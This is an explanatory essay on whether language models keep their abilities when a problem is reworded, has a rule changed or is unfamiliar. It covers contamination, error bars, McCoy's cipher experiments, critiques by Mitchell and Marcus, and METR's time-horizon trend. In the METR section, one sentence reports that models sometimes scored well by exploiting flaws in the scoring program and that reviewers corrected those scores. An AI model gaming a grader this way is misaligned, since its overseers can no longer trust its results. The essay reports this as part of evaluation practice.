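# Whether Language Models' Abilities Carry Over to Unfamiliar Framings of a Problem

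## What it means to change the framing of a problem

A language model is a computer program that continues text by calculating which words are likely to come next. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems in this way. Researchers measure their abilities with large sets of test questions, and scores have risen quickly. Yet some models that solve a problem in its usual form fail when someone rewords it, changes one of its rules or removes the hints that normally come with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, calls such abilities "jagged" because the same system can excel at difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks.

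Researchers disagree about what these failures show. Some think the models have learned how problems and their answers usually look, more than the reasoning that connects them. Others think the gaps close as models improve. The dispute matters for forecasting because many predictions about AI extrapolate from rising test scores. If high scores depend on familiar presentation, those predictions are less well supported.

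The *framing* of a problem is the wording, numbers, rules, cues and setting used to present it, as distinct from the reasoning needed to solve it. A *framing shift* is a change from a version of the problem common in a model's training data to a rarer one.

### How developers build a language model

In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to show how these predictions are scored. The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate", which is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and 3.0 for one in twenty. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called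 weights, to lower the average penalty.

Most companies keep the details of this process secret, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes every stage for one family of models. Pre-training covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The team then trained the models on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, followed by a shorter stage on long documents. Post-training used example answers for the models to imitate, then pairs of better and worse responses, and finally problems with a *verifiable reward*, a training signal from an automatic check of the answer, such as a unit test for code.

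Some models, called *reasoning models*, also learn to write out a long chain of working before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then interpreted each line of the riddle to fit that answer. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. The age of a study therefore matters, because a failure in a model that answers at once may disappear in one that tries several answers first.

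How much the later stages add is disputed. In Raschka's summary, pre-training supplies knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), likewise describes the later methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence of a predictor trained on a very large body of data. If they are right, the content and form of that data matter a lot, which is why changing a problem's form is an interesting test.

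### What a benchmark measures

A *benchmark* is a standard test for models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. The score measures only how many answers match, so it takes an inference to conclude from a score of 95% that a model can reason in several steps. Framing shifts are a way to check that inference.

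Take a problem of the same type:

*A baker fills 3 trays with 14 rolls each and sells 20 rolls. How many rolls are left?*

The answer is 42 − 20 = 22. A *surface change* alters names, numbers or wording but keeps the structure and difficulty the same. For example, a florist fills 4 buckets with 16 tulips each and sells 30, which leaves 34. If a model solves the baker's problem but regularly fails the florist's, its success depended on something particular to the first version, perhaps a memory of it. We learn much less from success on both, because the training data surely contain thousands of problems with this structure. If the baker instead has 47 trays of 386 rolls, the multiplication is harder, so a drop in accuracy could come from the arithmetic. Bean and colleagues point out that this happens with real tests. The AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators, uses numbers chosen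 to keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score on it would not predict how the model does with larger numbers.

A *counterfactual task* changes one rule of a familiar task. Suppose the baker writes all numbers in base 9, where "14" means one nine and four ones, or thirteen. Three trays then hold thirty-nine rolls, the baker sells eighteen (written "20"), and twenty-one are left (written "23"). A model that answers "22" has probably used ordinary arithmetic. The designer has to choose numbers that give different answers in the two bases. With "12" rolls to a tray, the correct answer is "16" in both, so a model that ignored the new rule would get full marks. Tests of this kind can show whether a model adapts a procedure or only repeats it. A wrong answer alone does not show whether the model missed the new rule or noticed it and then made a mistake in applying it. Yang, Yang and colleagues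 (2026), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, score these steps separately across 11 datasets, including one of 6,000 arithmetic items with a changed number base.

A third version contains *a cue that points to the wrong answer*. "The baker fills 3 trays with 14 rolls each and sells 20 *loaves*. How many rolls are left?" All 42 rolls are left, but "sells 20" followed by "how many are left" nearly always calls for a subtraction. A model that answers 22 has followed the usual pattern instead of the exact wording, but it may still be able to solve the problem. It may have treated "loaves" as a mistake and answered the question that the writer probably meant. Plenty of people would do the same, and in everyday use this is often helpful.

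In the last version, nobody states the problem neatly. At closing time the baker asks an AI assistant whether there are enough rolls for tomorrow's first order, and gives it access to the till records, the baking log and the staff's messages, one of which mentions a dropped tray. The sum is as easy as before, but the assistant has to work out that there is a sum to do, find the numbers and decide which are relevant. This version is the closest to ordinary work, so its results are the most informative about usefulness. They are also the hardest to interpret, because a failure could come from the search, a misread log or the subtraction, and the baker may not learn until the next morning, if ever, that the answer was wrong.

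### Out of distribution, but in what respect?

Researchers call an input *out of distribution* when it is unlike the examples in a model's training data. The term means little unless they specify how the input differs. The base-9 problem uses ordinary words and small numbers but a rare number system, while the problem about loaves is unusual only in one noun. Either could count as familiar or unfamiliar, depending on which feature one considers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists many such features for language models, including dialects, software tools, prompt styles, text length and the goals of the exchange.

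In a small experiment, the researcher can control the unfamiliar feature. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained only on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no typing errors. Typing errors are therefore entirely out of distribution for that model, and the researcher can add as many as the experiment needs. People outside the company that built a large commercial model can't do this with it, because they don't know what data it was trained on.

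*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) estimates how far chess positions are from a model's training text. Familiar positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Intermediate positions come from random legal moves and are absent from the database, but still somewhat resemble normal play. The most remote positions have pieces scattered at random over the board. The rules of chess stay the same throughout, and the feature that changes is how closely a position resembles recorded play. The database is only a stand-in for the training text, but it gives "unfamiliar" a definition that readers can examine and dispute.

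### Contamination

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. It is hard to avoid when developers train on much of the public internet. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how questions enter the data through copies of the benchmark's own files, blog posts, teaching materials and collections of practice questions. Developers can remove exact copies by searching for matching strings of words, but this search is more likely to miss paraphrases and translations.

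In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models, with at most 344 million weights, on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to about 10 copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, the scores fell to those of the models trained on no copies, which were practically zero.

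So a model that had memorised answers would score lower on new versions of the problems. These models were far too small to do competition mathematics without memorised answers, and a large model that had both memorised a test and learned the subject would lose only part of its score. Among larger models, the gain from having test questions in the training data also varies. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after further training on clean examples, and 53.3% when the examples included three copies of the benchmarks. But Meta's researchers estimated in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that 52% of one test of factual questions overlapped with their training data, and saw virtually no gain from the overlap.

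A drop in a model's score on reworded questions means something different if the model saw the original questions in training. Suppose a model scores 95% on the published questions and 90% on reworded ones. If it had memorised some of the answers, 90% is the better estimate of its ability, and the rewording only removed the benefit of memorisation. If it had never seen the questions, the rewording itself caused the drop, which is a more interesting finding. An experimenter can separate the two cases by writing new questions, keeping them private and testing the model on a standard and an altered version of each. Any gap between the two versions then cannot come from leaked answers.

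### How large is a drop?

The obvious unit is the *percentage point* (pp), the difference between two percentages. It can mislead near the top of the scale. A fall from 95% to 90% is 5 points, and so is a fall from 60% to 55%. In the first case the errors double, from 5 in 100 to 10. In the second they rise from 40 to 45, an increase of one eighth. The odds of success, meaning the number of successes for each failure, show the same contrast:

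| Fall in accuracy | Points lost | Errors per 100 | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 5 | 5 to 10 | 19 to 9 |
| 60% to 55% | 5 | 40 to 45 | 1.5 to 1.22 |

Someone who has to correct every mistake will care about the number of errors. The odds of a correct answer are more useful for comparing strong models with weak ones, because a model with 95% accuracy can gain at most five percentage points but can lose far more.

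A test score also needs an allowance for chance, because the questions are a sample of all those the test's designers could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error for right-or-wrong questions as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. With 90% accuracy on 100 questions, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 84% to 96%.

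A drop is a difference between two scores, and both are uncertain. If a model gets 95% on one set of 100 questions and 90% on a separate set of 100, the standard error of the difference is √(2.2² + 3.0²), or about 3.7 points, so the 5-point drop could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 questions in each set, the standard error is about 1.2 points, and the same drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Pairing each original question with its altered version also reduces the error, because a question that is hard in one form tends to be hard in the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the scores are subtracted. With 100 pairs and a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the standard error is about 2.7 points.

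Two practices make small drops in score look more certain than they are. One is to write ten variants of each problem and count them as ten independent questions. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times as large. The other is to test many models and report the one whose score fell. In *MathConstruct* (2025), one of 12 models scored 4.0 points lower, give or take 3.6, on reworded problems. That drop would count as significant if the study had tested only that model, but it was no longer significant after a correction for the 12 comparisons. Only 16.0% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

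### Why people should take the test too

Even a large and certain drop in accuracy may show only that the new version is harder. Most adults who can solve the baker's problem would be slower and make more mistakes in base 9, but that wouldn't mean they don't understand subtraction. Suppose a model falls from 95% to 80% on the base-9 version. If people fall from 95% to 82%, the added difficulty is enough to explain most of the model's drop, but if people stay at 94%, most of the drop needs another explanation.

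To compare people fairly with a model, researchers need to give them the same questions and enough time, as well as pencil and paper if the model may write out its working. The choice of participants also matters, since programmers encounter unusual number bases more often than most people do. Even similar drops in performance can have different causes. People may tire or lose track of a carried digit, while a model may revert to the more common procedure. Bean and colleagues found a human baseline of any kind in 32.4% of the benchmarks, so for many published results nobody knows how people would have done.

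### Three views and four questions

One view is that language models work mainly by *pattern completion*, meaning they produce the answer that usually follows text of a given kind, and that they fail when a case departs from the pattern. A second view is that measured trends have been steady enough to extrapolate, especially the trend in *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A third view is that ability grows mainly where answers can be checked during training, so rapid progress in mathematics and code is a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

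Studies of unfamiliar framings differ in which of four questions they address. Do models fail when only the wording or the numbers change? Do they follow the problem as stated when it contradicts the familiar version? Can they solve problems that differ from their training data in an important way? Do gains on benchmarks carry over to work without quick, clear feedback?

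## The view that language models complete patterns and fail when the pattern changes

The case for pattern completion starts from the uneven abilities of language models. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that their failures at basic tasks have persisted as models have improved. Among people, she writes, one skill can often predict similar skills. Someone who can multiply fractions can nearly always add whole numbers. She thinks this inference fails for language models.

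The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a related argument since the 1990s, and François Chollet, an AI researcher, has proposed a definition of intelligence that supports it. R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, and his colleagues ran experiments that link the argument closely to how the models are trained. These critics don't deny that the models can do impressive things. Mitchell's own list of the models' achievements includes gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and contributions to weather prediction and drug design.

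### The argument

None of them sets the argument out in exactly this form, but together their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the text that actually comes next.
2. A model can often produce likely text from stored associations between cues and answers, without working out why an answer is right.
3. Such associations give wrong answers where the usual link between cue and answer breaks.
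4. Tests drawn from familiar material cannot detect this, because on familiar material the associations and the reasoning lead to the same answers.
5. High scores on such tests therefore do not license predictions about unfamiliar cases.

Few people dispute the description of pre-training, although later stages of training reward other things, such as passing a unit test. People disagree mostly about how much of a model's success comes from stored associations, and how far those associations apply to unfamiliar framings of a problem.

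Marcus's oldest evidence is a small experiment from 1998, which he described to Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, a magazine interview from around the end of 2024. He trained simple neural networks, forerunners of today's models, to output whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number in binary ends in 0, as in 1010 for ten, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place, as in 1011 for eleven. Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at filling in between their examples and bad at going beyond them.

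A general rule can apply to unfamiliar cases. Marcus, *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, gives the example of a verb that the psychologist Steven Pinker invented, in a sentence where Yeltsin "outgorbacheved" Gorbachev. Anyone who knows the rule "add -ed" can form the past tense of a verb they have never heard, whatever it sounds like, whereas a system that relies on similarity has to find known verbs that are close enough to copy. Marcus thinks that people use similarity for irregular verbs such as "sing" and a rule for the rest, and that neural networks have no good way of acquiring rules that general.

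Mitchell's examples show how an ordinary test can miss the problem. In 2018, researchers reported that a neural network classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, but was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Rulers often appeared in photographs of malignant lesions but not in those of benign ones. If the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, the ruler is an equally good cue in both, and the score stays high. Exposing the shortcut requires photographs of malignant lesions without rulers, or of benign lesions with them.

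Psychologists who study infants and animals have long used controls of this kind, and Mitchell wants AI researchers to adopt them. In a 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she discusses Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof, but usually got them wrong when the questioner did not know the answer. He had been reacting to small movements that questioners made without noticing.

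Mitchell told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that dealing with novelty takes "world models" (internal representations of how things work) and the ability to draw analogies. She doesn't think language models have that capacity yet. In The Yale Review, she objects to predictions about AI and jobs partly because they rest on benchmarks, which she says have a poor record of predicting success in the real world. Her objection doesn't depend on models always lacking the capacity, only on benchmark scores failing to show whether they still lack it.

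### From next-word prediction to a testable claim

Testing this view requires saying which problems are unfamiliar and why they should be hard. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Embers of Autoregression* by reasoning from the training objective. Autoregression here means next-word prediction, and the "embers" are traces of it in tasks that seem unrelated to predicting words.

Their running example is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Each coded message has exactly one correct solution, so it shouldn't matter whether that solution is a common sentence or a strange one. A system that looks for the most probable answer, however, is in effect weighing two things, as Bayes' rule shows:

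P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the code. The second is how probable the candidate is as English, regardless of the code. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second has no influence. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exact, so wrong answers that look almost right keep some probability.

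In one test sentence, people's names were "chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". Invented numbers can show how this can happen. Suppose the model scores how well each word fits the encoded text, giving "chanted" 0.9 and "changed" 0.1, but "changed" is 50 times as common in such a sentence. Multiplying fit by relative frequency gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 × 50 = 5 for "changed", so the model writes "changed".

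If this view is right, models should be more accurate when the correct answer is likely text. They should also do better on common tasks than on rare ones, because a model that has seen few examples of a task will estimate less precisely how well an answer fits the input. Likely input text should help too, but less strongly and less consistently, since neural networks usually handle new inputs to a task they have learned.

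To vary the likelihood of the answers, the researchers took sentences from a news service, replaced some words with improbable ones, and then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" ended up as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". To vary how common the task was, they paired tasks that seemed equally complex. Models had to multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, or multiply by 7/5 and add 31, which has no special use. They sorted words into alphabetical order or reverse alphabetical order, and formed acronyms from the first letters of words or from the second letters. GPT-4 gave results such as these:

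| Task | What varied | More likely or common | Less likely or common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift-13 cipher | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swap "a", "an" and "the" with the word before | Answer | 83% | 2% |
| Encode in a shift-13 cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | Version of the game | 42% | 23% |

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the 2024 journal version by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, extended the study from two models to five and contains what is probably the cleanest result. The researchers counted how often each of the 25 possible shifts occurs in a large collection of web text, and found that 1, 3 and 13 are the most common. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of messages with each of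 these three shifts and less than 3% with any other. A shift of 2 can hardly be more difficult than a shift of 3, so difficulty does not explain the gap. When GPT-4 failed on rare shifts, it often produced a well-known saying or quotation. For one message about a university professor, it produced "To be or not to be".

Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggested a more general way of decoding, though its accuracy still peaked at a shift of 13. Input likelihood had little or no effect on most tasks, as the researchers had expected, but it had a large effect when models had to recall the birthdays of public figures, which nobody can deduce from a name.

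The researchers say that rare tasks are harder for language models than common ones, but not that models are incapable of rare tasks. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy on the ciphers substantially, but the differences remained.

### What a reasoning model changed

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a reasoning model. If the weakness came from answering without reasoning first, o1 should not have it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave o1 part of the same set of tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

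On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did nearly as well on the least likely answers as GPT-4 had done on the most likely, but its gap between the two kinds of answer was larger, at 45 percentage points compared with GPT-4's 38. The odds of success were about seven times as high for the most likely answers as for the least likely with GPT-4, and about thirteen times as high with o1.

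The gap between common and rare tasks mostly closed. For example, o1 got 100% of first-letter acronyms right and 99.9% of second-letter ones. Scores this close to perfect can hide a difference, so the researchers made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the answers to ciphers were less likely sentences, it did better with a shift of 13 than with 12. It also wrote far more working for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, though it got nearly all of both right.

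These results only partly support the pattern-completion view. As the view predicts, o1 is still affected by how likely the answer is. But a change in training removed most of another failure that the view had predicted, on the kind of task chosen to reveal it. Newer models may have reduced that failure further. Turner (2026) reports in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that the Stanford researchers Owen Queen and James Zou rechecked 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings no longer held or had become much weaker. The percentages for GPT-4 and o1 therefore describe older models, and only tests on current models can show whether rarity still lowers accuracy.

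### Skill and intelligence

Even a perfect score on every cipher would not show how much practice the model had needed, which is the main question for Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence" and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. The measure has to account for the system's priors (what it starts out with), its experience, and how far the tasks require it to generalise.

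Suppose two students get the same mark in an exam, one after studying for a week and the other after memorising past papers for ten years. The first will probably do better if the syllabus changes. Chollet argues that unlimited experience can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but hardly generalises at all. A rising benchmark score could therefore come from more efficient learning or from more practice, and we cannot tell which from the score alone. His ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to distinguish the two by using tasks that are easy for people but hard to prepare for by memorising.

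*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's definition ties intelligence so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the benchmark may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than intelligence in general. In practice, skill is also sufficient if developers can supply enough practice for a task. An employer who wants tax returns checked, for example, will not care how many returns the model saw in training. Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence therefore matters most for work that nobody could have prepared the model for.

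### When a pattern becomes a method

The argument depends on contrasting associations with reasoning, but an association can be very general. "After a coded message with shift *n*, write each letter moved back *n* places" describes a pattern in text and is also the complete method for solving a shift cipher. A model that had learned this pattern for every *n* would be doing what a person does to solve the cipher.

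Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, illustrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. He writes each solution as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols. The first 16 symbols of each sentence give the starting position and the rest give the moves, so predicting the next word means predicting the next move. The puzzle has more than 10 trillion solvable positions, so a model could not rely on having seen them all. If it could solve any scrambled puzzle, Bhatia suggests, one could argue that it had learned to solve the puzzle, although its training had rewarded only imitation.

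In Marcus's experiment with even numbers, two rules fit all of the training examples: "copy the number" and "copy every digit except the last, then write 0". The networks behaved as if they had learned the second, narrower rule, where people would expect the first. This result can't show that much larger networks with far more varied training always do the same.

Marcus looks at whether a model's method still works when the problem gets bigger. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Someone who understands the method can use it with any number of discs. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus cites Apple research in which reasoning models failed to do this reliably. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he adds a Tufts University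 study of models that control robots. On a version with three blocks, the best of these models succeeded 34% of the time, while a hybrid of a neural network and a conventional planning program succeeded 95% of the time. With four blocks, which neither system had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the ordinary models never finished.

Marcus concedes that the hybrid was built for the purpose. The comparison is good evidence that an explicit procedure helps but weaker evidence about whether a general model could learn one.

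### How far "familiar" can stretch

A more serious difficulty is that people often decide whether a problem was familiar after they have seen the result. If a model solves the problem, a critic can say that something like it must have been in the training data, and if the model fails, that the problem was too far from the data. The view then can't be used to predict whether a model will succeed.

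Recent results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with this view. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including a question in Ramsey theory that the mathematician Timothy Gowers had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. The proofs surely use some known techniques, but nearly all proofs do, and by that standard almost any problem would count as familiar. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) looks for a better description of the problems that suit language models, but says he has no crisp one. He rules out the idea that models are good only at finding counterexamples, because they have also proved difficult statements. He also doubts that they are better than people at every part of mathematics, because, given their speed, they would then have produced many more results.

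When OpenAI released another large set of mathematical results in October, Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the system might be a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or might exploit automatic proof checking and artificial training data with "no generality whatsoever" outside mathematics. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Marcus called this "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. He does not call these results familiar.

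Both replies are reasonable, but they support a narrower claim than the original. The original claim was that neural networks break down far from their training examples, while the narrower one is that success in mathematics may not carry over to fields without automatic checks, or to work without an expert guide. The narrower claim may well be right, but it no longer follows from the premises about next-word prediction alone, because it depends on what later training adds.

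Measuring familiarity before the test prevents people from redefining "familiar" to fit the result. McCoy and colleagues did this by counting ciphers in web text, and Pleiss and colleagues did it with their database of chess games. Nobody has an equally simple count for a research problem in group theory.

### People also find unfamiliar versions harder

McCoy and colleagues did not test people on their tasks, so they acknowledge in the journal version that they cannot make strong claims about whether the effects differ between models and humans.

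Earlier research has found milder versions of these effects in humans, who do better on tasks they have trained for and read likely sentences more easily. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people would show smaller gaps because they can hold an abstract procedure in mind and apply it deliberately. If that is the reason, a model that writes out its reasoning should also show smaller gaps, and o1 did show smaller gaps on rare tasks.

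The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument against Marcus some years earlier. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, he asked a five-year-old the questions Marcus had used to test a GPT model. He argued that people have world models only in a loose sense, as messy habits of thought that come close to the ideal when they work well. In his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that Alexander's argument, including the point that models keep improving, was true as far as it went. Mitchell also accepts part of this argument. She told Riley that individual humans often don't have very general intelligence, and that much of our generality comes from living among other people.

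The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. If they are right, comparing models with humans is still useful for judging whether a new version of a problem is harder, but it is a poor way to predict what a model will do next. This would weaken arguments made by critics as well as enthusiasts. For example, a model's failure at a simple puzzle would be weak evidence that it will fail at a difficult proof.

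### What would change their minds

In 2014 Marcus proposed a test in which an AI system would watch a film and answer questions about it, such as why a character did something or why a line is funny. He told Hoffmann that he would be "genuinely impressed" by a system that could do this as reliably as an average person with new films that were not in its training data. Requiring new films makes this a fair test of his view, although he gave no pass mark. He also wanted to know the procedure, system design, training and failure rate behind the mathematical results of October 2026. The failure rate is especially relevant because a model that solves ten of the twelve problems it tries is far more reliable than one that solves ten of ten thousand.

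Mitchell asks for experiments that vary the questions and rule out shortcuts. Consistent success in them would count against her position, though she has not set a threshold. Chollet's definition of intelligence implies a different kind of evidence, a system that learns new tasks from about as little experience as people need.

The work on ciphers provides the clearest test. The prediction of McCoy and colleagues would fail for a model that scored equally well on common and rare versions of a task, and on likely and unlikely answers, provided the tasks were hard enough for the model to make some mistakes.

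## The view that measured trends can be extrapolated

Forecasters who extrapolate from measured trends accept most of the failures that Mitchell and Marcus describe. They think a single failure is a poor predictor of what future models can do, because later models often succeed at the same task. For example, o1 mostly closed GPT-4's gap between common and rare tasks. If findings about language models become outdated as quickly as Queen and Zou's recheck suggests, today's failures are weak evidence about the models of 2028.

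Averages over many tasks change more regularly than scores on single tasks. In a suite of 228 tasks, one surprising failure lowers the average by less than half a percentage point, and surprising successes partly offset it. A forecaster can therefore expect the average to keep rising without knowing which tasks the next model will solve or how the models work. If pattern completion limits the models, it did so while the averages rose, so the trend already includes its effects. The forecaster assumes only that the causes of past growth, such as larger training runs and better methods, will continue for a while.

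The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Several forecasting groups have used the trend, including the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

### Measuring difficulty in human working time

Most benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate because they stop at 100%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring the length of the tasks that models can complete, which has no upper limit. METR's blog post of the same title (2025) explains why length is a sensible choice. AI agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps, seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single actions. The time a task took human experts also strongly predicted whether a model would complete it.

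METR begins with a suite of tasks. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The longest take a skilled person up to about 30 hours. A typical task is to write a function or train a program to classify data. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR then pays professionals, who average about five years' relevant experience, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. Each task usually gets about four attempts. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid timings and uses an expert's figure instead. The professionals know as little about a task's background as the model does, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons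 of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer, and says that someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

Next, the model attempts every task, usually six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model scored well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and correct those scores.

### From success rates to a time horizon

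Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and always stays between 0 and 1:

P(success at length t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and METR estimates h and b for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Halving the task length multiplies the odds of success by exp(b).

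Suppose b is 0.6, a value chosen here for illustration. Halving the length then multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which takes ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.3 halvings, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% one. Kwa and colleagues found roughly that ratio in their data. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the curve gives:

| Time the task takes a skilled person | Predicted success |
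|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% |
| 8 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 160 hours | 23% |
| 2,000 hours | 3% |

By the same formula, this model would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes. It would fail about one in 45 half-hour tasks. A critic who looks for failures on short tasks will therefore find many, but they won't contradict the trend.

The formula is less trustworthy at these extremes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even the 80% horizon isn't measured independently. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) explains that one curve with two adjustable numbers has to fit the whole range, so a model that improves on tasks it rarely solves can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

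*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems. It also considers an alternative to METR's curve, exponential decay, where each extra hour multiplies the chance of success by the same fraction. Exponential decay has no separate steepness, so its 80% horizon is always about a third of its 50% horizon. With METR's curve, that ratio is fitted to the data, which requires estimating one more number per model.

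A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can work alone, as people often assume. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

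### The trend up to November 2026

To measure progress, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, at around 50 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

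METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the calculation with a larger suite of tasks. It kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and found the same doubling time as before, 196 days. The doubling time among recent models has been shorter, at around four months.

By then the suite was running out of difficult tasks. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and in May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of which no public model had solved before. METR (2026) called the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement", but could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. The results are therefore weak evidence that the trend held, since the test could not have shown that the model was well above it.

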